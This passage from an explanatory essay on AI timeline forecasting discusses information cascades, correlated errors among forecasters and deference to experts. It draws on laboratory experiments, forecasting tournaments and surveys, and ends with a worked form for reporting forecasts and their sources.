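3. If Hana and Igor have both said yes, Kemal knows of two pieces of evidence for yes. Even if his own points to no, he is outvoted two to one, so he says yes.
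4. Lucy knows that Kemal would have said yes whatever he had found, so she learns nothing from his answer. She is in the same position as he was and also says yes, as does everyone after her.

This is an information cascade. If Hana and Igor disagree, their evidence cancels out and Kemal starts again as if he were first.

Any such pair is right together with a probability of 4/9 and wrong together with a probability of 1/9. Otherwise they disagree and the next pair takes over. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

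(1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

The crowd is wrong one time in five, however large it grows. If people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, the error rate rises to two in seven. If 101 people instead revealed their own evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. After the first two matching answers, everyone else would agree whether the answer was right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't satisfy Goldman's condition, and a hundred people saying yes provide only as much evidence as two.

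A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the crowd less accurate. If Hana is right 70% of the time and everyone else two-thirds of the time, Igor should follow her even when his own evidence disagrees. So should everyone after him, which means the crowd is wrong whenever Hana is, 30% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research, notes that the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem. A group discussing timelines could likewise let its best-known forecaster speak last.

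Cascades are also fragile, so the consensus they produce can look solid and still collapse after fairly weak news. If someone publishes one new piece of evidence for no after Hana and Igor have said yes, the next person whose own evidence points to no will find the evidence balanced and say so.

The cascade in this model depends on people giving crude answers, such as yes or no. Kemal says yes whatever his evidence, but he would put the chance at 89% if his evidence agreed with the others' and at 67% if it didn't. If he gave that number, Lucy could work out what he had found, and there would be no cascade. Similarly, someone who gives a probability for a stated year reveals more about their evidence than someone who says they have "short timelines".

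In Banerjee's model, people can get stuck on a wrong value even though they choose from a continuous range, because only an exact match earns a reward and some people have no evidence of their own. If the person before you may have found the exact answer, changing it slightly guarantees a miss. A timeline that is a year off is still useful, so there is less reason to copy someone's date exactly. But many people have no evidence of their own about timelines, and for them copying a well-known forecaster's median is the obvious choice.

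### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with groups of six people, who guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Each person privately saw one ball, whose colour pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the 45 runs. Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and also found substantial cascades when people were rewarded for conforming.

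Six guesses are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran 322 sequences with 20 or 40 students each. A cascade formed in every sequence, but only 25 sequences had one that never broke. In 84% of breaks, the student who broke the cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it, so breaks usually gave the other students new information. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in over 21% of cases, whereas a broken right cascade was followed by a wrong one in less than 6%. Given enough time, guesses should therefore drift towards the right answer, but slowly, because nearly four in five of the broken wrong cascades formed again around the same wrong answer.

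People in these experiments trust their own evidence more than they should in theory. *Do We Follow Others When We Should* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments. When people would have done best to follow others against their own evidence, they earned only 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random. Other economists have disputed how Weizsäcker estimated the payoffs.

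These results count against the idea that a rational cascade could hold a community to one date for years. But every student saw a ball and knew exactly how reliable everyone else's was as evidence. Someone who has never studied AI progress has no evidence of their own that could break a cascade, and can't easily tell how much the previous speakers knew. Communities that discuss timelines may therefore correct themselves less often than the students did.

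### When people see each other's estimates

Timelines are numbers, so experiments in which people estimate quantities are a closer match. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

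When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The students also grew more confident, and the truth often fell near the edge of the group's range or outside it.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individual students' estimates had improved. The researchers accepted this in Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues' *Reply to Farrell* (2011), and explained how it fits with their result. With squared errors,

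average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance from the group's average. If people move closer together while their average stays where it was, the typical person must become more accurate.

For example, suppose AGI will arrive in 2035, and three people forecast 2030, 2045 and 2060. After a discussion, they say 2040, 2045 and 2050.

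| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average date | 2045 | 2045 |
| Error of the average, squared | 100 | 100 |
| Diversity | 150 | 17 |
| Average individual error, squared | 250 | 117 |
| Does the range include 2035? | Yes | No |

Each person may have benefited from the discussion, since their forecasts are on average closer to the truth. But someone who consults all three gets the same average as before and a misleading range. Farrell's point matters most to a person who wants to improve their own forecast, while the Zurich result matters most to anyone counting independent opinions.

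Later studies found that social influence sometimes improves the group's average too. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Reply to Bruggeman*, explain that this can happen in a group without a dominant member if the more accurate people change their estimates less than the others do, because the average then moves towards them. For AI timelines, the people who are most stubborn about their dates would have to be the best forecasters, and nobody has checked whether they are.

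In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their average, groups did better if members had roughly equal influence. When a few people gave enormous estimates, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because those estimates then counted for less.

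AI timelines often have a long tail of very late dates, so they resemble the second case. If nine people say 2040 and one says 2540, their average is 2090. The median is still 2040, so a reader can use it to solve this problem without giving anyone extra influence. In the Zurich experiment, the students' average first estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while their median was 130, much closer to the right answer of 184.

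### Agreement doesn't measure the correlation

The effective-number formula requires a value for ρ. Nobody can calculate ρ from the forecasts' errors yet, because AGI hasn't arrived by the definitions used in most of these forecasts. Estimating it from how closely the forecasts agree doesn't work either.

In the simple model, the expected variance among forecasts of the same event is σ²(1 − ρ). This variance reflects only the errors that forecasters don't share, so if everyone is wrong by the same 15 years, their dates agree perfectly.

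Suppose 20 forecasts have a standard deviation of three years. Either of the following could be true.

| | Typical error of one forecast | ρ | Effective number | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, independent forecasters | 3 years | 0 | 20 | 0.7 years |
| Forecasters with a large shared error | 10 years | 0.91 | 1.1 | 9.6 years |

Matching forecasts look the same whether or not the forecasters reached them independently. Disagreement doesn't show that forecasts are independent either. If one forecaster always takes another's date and adds ten years, the two never agree, but their errors are perfectly correlated.

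Studies of expert judgement in other fields, where the answers are known, also give little reason to rely on agreement. Cooke (2025) draws on a large collection of these studies in *Wisdom or Madness* and concludes that how much experts agree does not predict how well a panel performs.

These fields don't supply a value of ρ to borrow, either. Cooke describes the dependence between experts' median estimates as modest. But *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) found correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher in 93% of the studies it examined, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). If every pair of experts were correlated that strongly, no panel would be worth more than one and a half independent experts. The 2020 paper also tested three experts on ten questions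 and found a correlation of 0.68 between one pair and −0.63 between another. Experts who err in opposite directions are unusually valuable because their errors cancel out, but ten questions are too few to be sure that the second pair errs this way.

### Estimating it from questions about the near future

The best available evidence on ρ would come from AI forecasts that have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, some of them about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey about a single year. Both mainly measure accuracy, which the next section discusses, but the same data could show which forecasters' errors are correlated.

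To check whether two people tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions, a researcher would subtract the right answer from each forecast, put all the errors on a common scale, multiply the two people's errors on each question, and average the products. The researcher should not use the usual correlation coefficient, because it first subtracts each person's average error. If two people both expect AI to progress too slowly on every question, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, their correlation coefficient will be zero. Most groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so the coefficient would hide an error they are likely to share.

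Even with 38 questions, a measured correlation of 0.5 between two people's errors would have a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7. Twenty forecasts could then be equivalent to as few as 1.4 independent ones or as many as about four. Including more pairs of people would reduce this uncertainty less than it seems, since they all answered the same questions.

That interval also assumes that the questions are independent, but AI questions from the same few years are not. One unexpected breakthrough can make forecasts of a dozen benchmarks wrong at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) addresses a similar problem in scoring experts, where a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because of "one shared anomaly". We may learn little more about ρ from a dozen benchmark questions affected by the same breakthrough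 than from one.

Forecasters' errors may also be correlated differently on next year's benchmarks than on the arrival of AGI. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI models used as judges, found that correlations measured on one set of items could mislead when the pattern of errors changed. The largest component of the shared errors came from some items being harder than others. Re-estimating the correlations took about 25 to 100 items with trusted answers from the new setting. AI judges are not human forecasters, but re-estimating the correlation for forecasts of AGI's arrival would also require trusted answers, which don't exist yet.

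Estimating every correlation separately makes the problem harder. Twenty forecasters form 190 pairs, and *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of resolved cases needed to combine experts almost optimally can grow exponentially when their evidence may be related in any way. It is more practical to sort forecasters into groups, then estimate one correlation within groups and another between them. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) does something similar with consultants, engineers and academics, using 11 questions with known answers. For timelines, forecasters could be grouped by tracing their forecasts to their sources.

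The eight published forecasts traced earlier show how far this can take us. Three use the AI Futures Model and two descend from Cotra's report. Assume a correlation of 0.8 within each of these families, treat the other three forecasts as separate, and try several values for the correlation between families. (They forecast different milestones, so this is only a rough illustration.)

| Correlation between families | Effective number of the eight forecasts |
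|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |

Raising the correlation within families from 0.8 to 1 only lowers the middle figure from 2.2 to 2.1. The result depends mainly on how likely forecasters with different methods are to be wrong together, which tracing their sources can't fully establish. A reader who doesn't know ρ can still use a range like this one, but any conclusion that holds only at the low end of the range of correlations is doubtful.

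### Why double counting makes a forecast too narrow

Treating dependent forecasts as independent makes the pooled forecast too certain. Suppose 20 forecasts centre on 2040, each with a standard deviation of ten years. If their errors were independent, the pooled forecast would have a 95% range of about 2036 to 2044. If the errors were correlated at ρ = 0.5, the range would be about 2026 to 2054. Someone using the narrow range might decide not to prepare for AGI arriving before 2036. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) shows how to allow for dependence and finds that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to how much there is.

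The same thing happens with probabilities. Imagine that two people start at even odds on AGI by 2035. Both read a report that makes it three times as likely relative to the alternative, and each also has separate evidence that doubles the odds. Each arrives at odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. A listener who takes them for independent sources will multiply the odds to get 36 to 1, or 97%. But that counts the report twice. The correct odds are

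3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1,

or 92%. To get this right, the listener has to know how much of each opinion came from the report. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied this problem of experts whose opinions overlap because they share information.

Most published summaries avoid the worst of this by averaging people's probabilities instead of multiplying their odds. The average of 20 copies of a forecast is the same forecast, so the copies don't make it narrower. But double counting still pulls the combined date towards the most popular source, as in the earlier example of Maria and her friends.

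A survey's margin of error can also be misleading. If AI Impacts surveyed ten times as many researchers, it would know much more precisely what researchers believe, but any error they share would be as large as before. We can therefore learn little about when AGI will arrive from the margin around their median date.

### When a good shared source does little harm

The formula for the effective number compares a group with one of its own members and doesn't show how accurate that member is, so a group with a low effective number can still forecast well. Twenty people who copy one forecaster with a typical error of three years count as one independent opinion, and their average is typically off by three years. Ten fully independent forecasters with a typical error of 12 years count as ten, but their average is typically off by 3.8 years.

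In a cascade, too, if the first speaker always knows the answer, everyone who copies them will be right. In Cooke's data, dependence between experts' medians was associated with worse calibration but smaller percentage errors, so dependence isn't always harmful in practice.

For AGI, though, nobody can tell yet how good a shared source is, because no forecaster has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. The typical error of a single forecast, σ, is therefore as uncertain as ρ.

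## Choosing whom to defer to and reporting it

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, so anyone who relies on another person's forecast of when AGI will arrive has to judge that person by other evidence, such as how they did on shorter-term questions, what they predicted long ago and what they stand to gain. Some people think that anyone who works on AI shouldn't rely on another person's forecast.

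### Whether to defer at all

Benson-Tilsen thinks some deference is unavoidable because people care about far more questions than they can study. Someone can become an expert on vaccines, tariffs or AI timelines, but not on all of them. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he calls doubting an important belief "a fearsome undertaking" and considers it respectable for people to leave that work to others, as long as they admit it. He considers it least respectable to defer and pretend otherwise.

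Experts may also know things that an outsider can't work out by reasoning, such as how well an unreleased model performs. Combined forecasts also have a good record. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

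One writer on the EA Forum who had tried deferring half-seriously considered rolling a die to choose a forecaster, then planning a career around that person's timeline. The writer now thinks blind deference is a mistake. Experts disagree, so anyone who wants to defer to them must first decide which ones. One could choose superforecasters for their good general records or the heads of AI companies for their inside information. The choice matters a great deal, because most forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* predict much less progress than the company leaders expect.

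Someone who copies a date also can't tell how new evidence affects it, and has to wait for the source to react. Combined forecasts have a good record, which is a reason to consult them, but they will get worse if too many contributors copy dates instead of working out their own.

In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai objected that people entering the field could have become experts themselves. He argued that newcomers could have read what Yudkowsky and others had written, looked for considerations those writers had missed, and reached their own conclusions. He also gave examples of Yudkowsky's judgements that had seemed wrong to him at the time, such as the idea that a small team could win the race to build AI while also doing the extra work to make it safe.

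Benson-Tilsen thought each question would take a career to master, and said he certainly couldn't have mastered one when he was just starting out. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young when he did much of his strategic thinking. Benson-Tilsen and Dai were closer than their argument suggests, since Benson-Tilsen said that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer and instead become experts in the key questions, even if it took a lot of effort.

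On timelines, Dai's argument is the stronger one for people whose work depends on the date. Improving a forecast doesn't require a whole career, as titotal showed by finding a bug in the AI 2027 model. A timeline also consists of several separate judgements, so a newcomer can investigate one, such as whether success on tidy tasks carries over to real work, and defer on the rest. A hospital manager who needs a rough date for a ten-year plan has no duty to investigate and can reasonably defer on all of them.

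### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast several AI results that people can now check. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened by mid-2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
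| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in language models explains much of all four outcomes. Multiplying the four ratios would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but this assumes that the outcomes were unrelated. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to three.

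Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress. A superforecaster's record on other subjects would have been a poor reason to prefer their AI forecasts.

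Someone who extended current trends would have scored at least as well as a typical expert, partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen. A good short-range score may therefore be evidence of little more than a willingness to extend trends.

In another survey, run by the publication AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most of them were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

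| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

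The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and much worse on revenue. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the growth rates the forecasters mentioned would have led to revenue of at most about $19 billion.

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland writes that a naive reading of the accurate benchmark forecasts suggests the world is roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, the group's median date. But participants who expected it later than 2030 scored slightly better, though the difference could be chance. The same reasoning would support their later dates too.

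People can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. A reader deciding which of two such forecasters to trust needs questions that the two would answer differently, such as how much of an accountant's job AI will be doing in two years.

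Individual rankings should also be read with care. Kokotajlo came 41st, but he answered before the results of OpenAI's o3 model came out, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Among the 138 people who answered before o3, he came eighth. Cotra came third, so her failed 2020 forecast is weak evidence against her newer ones.

For now, a good short-range record is more a reason to trust someone's next few benchmark forecasts than to trust their distant dates. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, though that result concerns risk rather than timelines. A closer test will come in 2030, when the organisers can check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A bad record can be more informative. If someone's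 reasons for a late date implied that AI couldn't do what it did in 2025, they should have changed either the date or the reasons.

### Yudkowsky's past predictions

Yudkowsky has been making predictions about AI for decades. After he began saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, Garfinkel (2022) examined his record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The post is about how far to trust Yudkowsky on risk, but its two clearest examples are predicted dates.

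In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also discusses a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a crucial insight and creating, with little computing power, an AI that would improve itself and quickly transform the world. AI progress has in fact taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. (Hanson had misses too. In the same debate he praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.)

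Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. He said he had cherry-picked his examples. After discussion, he accepted that he hadn't done enough to weigh them against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights, but he still thought they suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

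The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and that people without one have mostly never made a big claim. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a claim and everyone else in the field gives it 10%. If we halve Yudkowsky's figure and give him 30% of the weight, we get

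0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%,

about twice the 10% we would get by ignoring him. Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision in such an uncertain field, and that deference is more useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously than for setting probabilities.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions now. For example, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction barely improves humanity's chances of survival if AI is 99.99% certain to cause extinction anyway, but if the risk from AI is 50%, preventing the pandemic has half the value it would have if AI posed no risk.

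For timelines, Shah's objection is hard to avoid, because a timeline consists of probabilities. The person who first saw why AGI matters may not be the best judge of when it will come. Yudkowsky's two early dates are relevant because both were too soon. But examples chosen because they were wrong can't show how often someone is wrong. A fuller list would include his 2021 argument that Cotra's date was too late. A fair check would collect all of a person's dated forecasts before looking at how any turned out.

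Ngo argued that such checks also favour people who say little, and people who report a blend of others' opinions, because they penalise bold mistakes. People who then choose the forecaster with the fewest mistakes may end up deferring to someone who is deferring to someone else.

### Incentives and selection

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people in AI were under pressure to predict AGI soon, and called short timelines a scam. Such pressure could come from fundraising, because saying that AGI is near may help an AI company attract investors or a safety organisation attract donors.

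Scott Alexander objected that Taylor had listed only pressures to predict AGI early. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressures to predict it late, in which case hers was no evidence of the overall direction of bias. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written that other essay without lying, and that courts hear both sides because some cases turn out to be stronger than others. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. That would be a better test than either essay, since Kokotajlo's remark that people with short timelines often kept quiet suggests at least some pressure against predicting AGI early.

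The heads of AI companies have as strong an incentive as anyone to predict fast progress, yet in Todd's comparison their forecasts were only slightly too fast, while most other groups' were too slow. An incentive alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a forecast. The comparison doesn't refute Taylor, though, because people can be pressured to say something that happens to be true.

A report that Anthropic published in October 2026 illustrates how hard it is to separate incentives from knowledge. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the 1,334 staff who responded expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 US adults. A Nobel-level discovery isn't AGI, so these are not AGI timelines. Staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%.

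The two groups largely agreed about today's AI. About a quarter of each thought that AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian article, argues that if better access to AI explained the gap, the groups should disagree about today's AI too. But IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, points out that Anthropic's staff often try models before their release. Watching those models improve could change their forecasts more than their view of today's AI.

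Experience with AI may explain part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030. The figure was 28% among those who had never used it and 96% among Anthropic's staff. But people who already expect a lot from AI are probably keener to use it, and even keener to work at Anthropic. The staff also benefit if investors expect rapid progress, and colleagues may adopt each other's views.

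Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by asking people for their forecasts when they accept a job and again a year later. If recruits' first answers were much the same as the staff's, selection would explain most of the gap. If their answers changed after they joined, they would have either learned something or conformed. Until someone does this, a reader can treat the staff as well informed but shouldn't count their forecasts as 1,334 independent opinions.

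### Deferring to people who reason as you do

People often defer to those who share their values and habits of thought. One forum user defended this by arguing that such people's conclusions are an estimate of what you would have concluded yourself with more time. The economist Philip Trammell long held that members of the effective altruism community should defer to each other no more than to anyone else on disputed questions. He now proposes that you should move towards a group's unusual view if you know that the group started with ordinary views and changed them because of what it learned. If the view was unusual from the start, he thinks you should move away from it, towards what everyone else thinks.

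Applied to timelines, his example starts with a population in which half are sceptics, who initially give a 33% chance of AGI by 2035, and half are enthusiasts, who initially give 50%. Farah then does some research. Everyone knows that it had a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 17 percentage points in her estimate, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 80% chance of justifying no change. She now says 50%.

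- A stranger can't tell whether Farah is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so the stranger should raise their own estimate by only a ninth of 17 points, or about two points.
- A friend who remembers that Farah was a sceptic knows that she found something, and should raise their own estimate by the full 17 points.

Knowing Farah's history helps the friend, and would help just as much if the friend reasoned quite differently from her. Similarly, we learn more about the evidence from someone who moved their AGI forecast from 2060 to 2035 after studying it than from someone who has always expected AGI within ten years. This holds only if the evidence changed the person's mind. If their friends changed it instead, knowing the history should make us more cautious.

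Ngo objected that a group with unusual starting views may deserve trust because those views keep turning out right. Effective altruists have long taken seriously possibilities that sounded like science fiction, and some have since become real. Trammell replied that outsiders can see that record too, so the group's members need a reason to think they judge it better. He also warned against dismissing sceptics because they haven't studied the arguments, since their decision not to study them is some evidence of how plausible the arguments seem.

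People who reason alike tend to make the same mistakes. If you already have your own impression, a forecaster who reasons differently from you will usually improve it more than one of similar ability who reasons as you do.

### A form for reporting a forecast

*Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends that people who adjust a probability because of others' opinions also share the unadjusted one. Benson-Tilsen also wants them to name their sources, so that listeners don't count the same source twice, and to say what would make them stop trusting each one. Forecasters could report all of this on a short form, along with the weight they give each source.

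Sofia, an invented planner for a group of hospitals, has filled it in below. One of her sources is Vera, an invented forecaster who publishes a timelines model.

| Question | Sofia's answer |
|---|---|
| What are you forecasting? | AI that does all non-physical work as well as a good professional, by the end of 2035 |
| What is your independent impression? | 20% |
| What is it based on? | METR's time horizons, and how slowly her hospitals adopt software |
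| What is your adjusted forecast? | 38% |
| Which sources did you use, and with what weights? | Her own impression, 40%; Vera's model, March 2026 version (60%), 40%; a 2026 survey of AI researchers (30%), 20% |
| What would end your trust in Vera? | A serious error in the model that Vera doesn't correct, or two bad misses in her next three benchmark forecasts |
| What would end your trust in the survey? | A different wording of the question moving the answer by more than 20 points |

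Her adjusted forecast is

0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%.

People with no independent impression can say so and divide all the weight in their forecast among their sources. They may still have something of their own to report, such as which experts' arguments made sense to them.

The last two questions are included because someone who defers may be unable to judge an argument about AI. Benson-Tilsen points out that such a person can still respond to evidence about the source, such as visible errors, past arguments that proved wrong, or fake credentials. If Sofia stopped trusting Vera and kept the other two weights in the same proportion, her forecast would fall to 23%.

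If a critic attacks Vera's model, Sofia can say that she relies on it and refer the critic to Vera. Benson-Tilsen thinks people should respect this answer, and should expect those whom others rely on to be more willing to debate. Sofia may not need Vera's forecast for her own decision. If the hospitals should prepare for anything with more than a 10% chance, her own estimate of 20% is enough to justify preparing.

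Now suppose a reader has Sofia's form, a similar one from Tomas, and Vera's published forecast.

| Forecaster | Independent impression | Sources | Reported forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 20% | Herself 40%, Vera 40%, survey 20% | 38% |
| Tomas | 40% | Himself 50%, Vera 50% | 50% |
| Vera | 60% | Herself 100% | 60% |

The average of the three reported forecasts is 49%, and Vera's opinion has 63% of the weight. With the forms, the reader can go back to the four underlying figures, which are Sofia's 20%, Tomas's 40%, Vera's 60% and the survey's 30%. Their average is 37.5%. A reader who trusts Vera more can count her twice on purpose, which gives 42%.

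The form also helps when a source changes its forecast. If Vera lowers hers to 45%, the reader can enter the new figure once and doesn't have to wait for Sofia and Tomas to revise theirs. And if Sofia had left out her independent impression, the reader could recover it from the rest:

(38% − 0.4 × 60% − 0.2 × 30%) ÷ 0.4 = 20%.

This removes only the double counting that people know about and report. If Vera's model also uses METR's time horizons, an error in METR's data would affect both her forecast and Sofia's independent impression. Weights are also hard to know. One forecaster, who gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, usually states probabilities close to their unadjusted view to avoid starting a chain of deference. But the forecaster finds it hard to separate their adjusted and unadjusted views, because even the unadjusted one comes from talking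 to many people.

Anyone planning around these forecasts should also look at them separately before averaging them. Suppose one source expects AGI in 2029 and another in 2049. A ten-year research programme that starts in 2027 would finish two years before the average date of 2039, but eight years too late if the first source is right. Ngo therefore recommends working out the best plan under each view and then looking for a compromise between the plans. Here, the compromise might be to start the programme but choose projects for its first two years that would be useful on their own.
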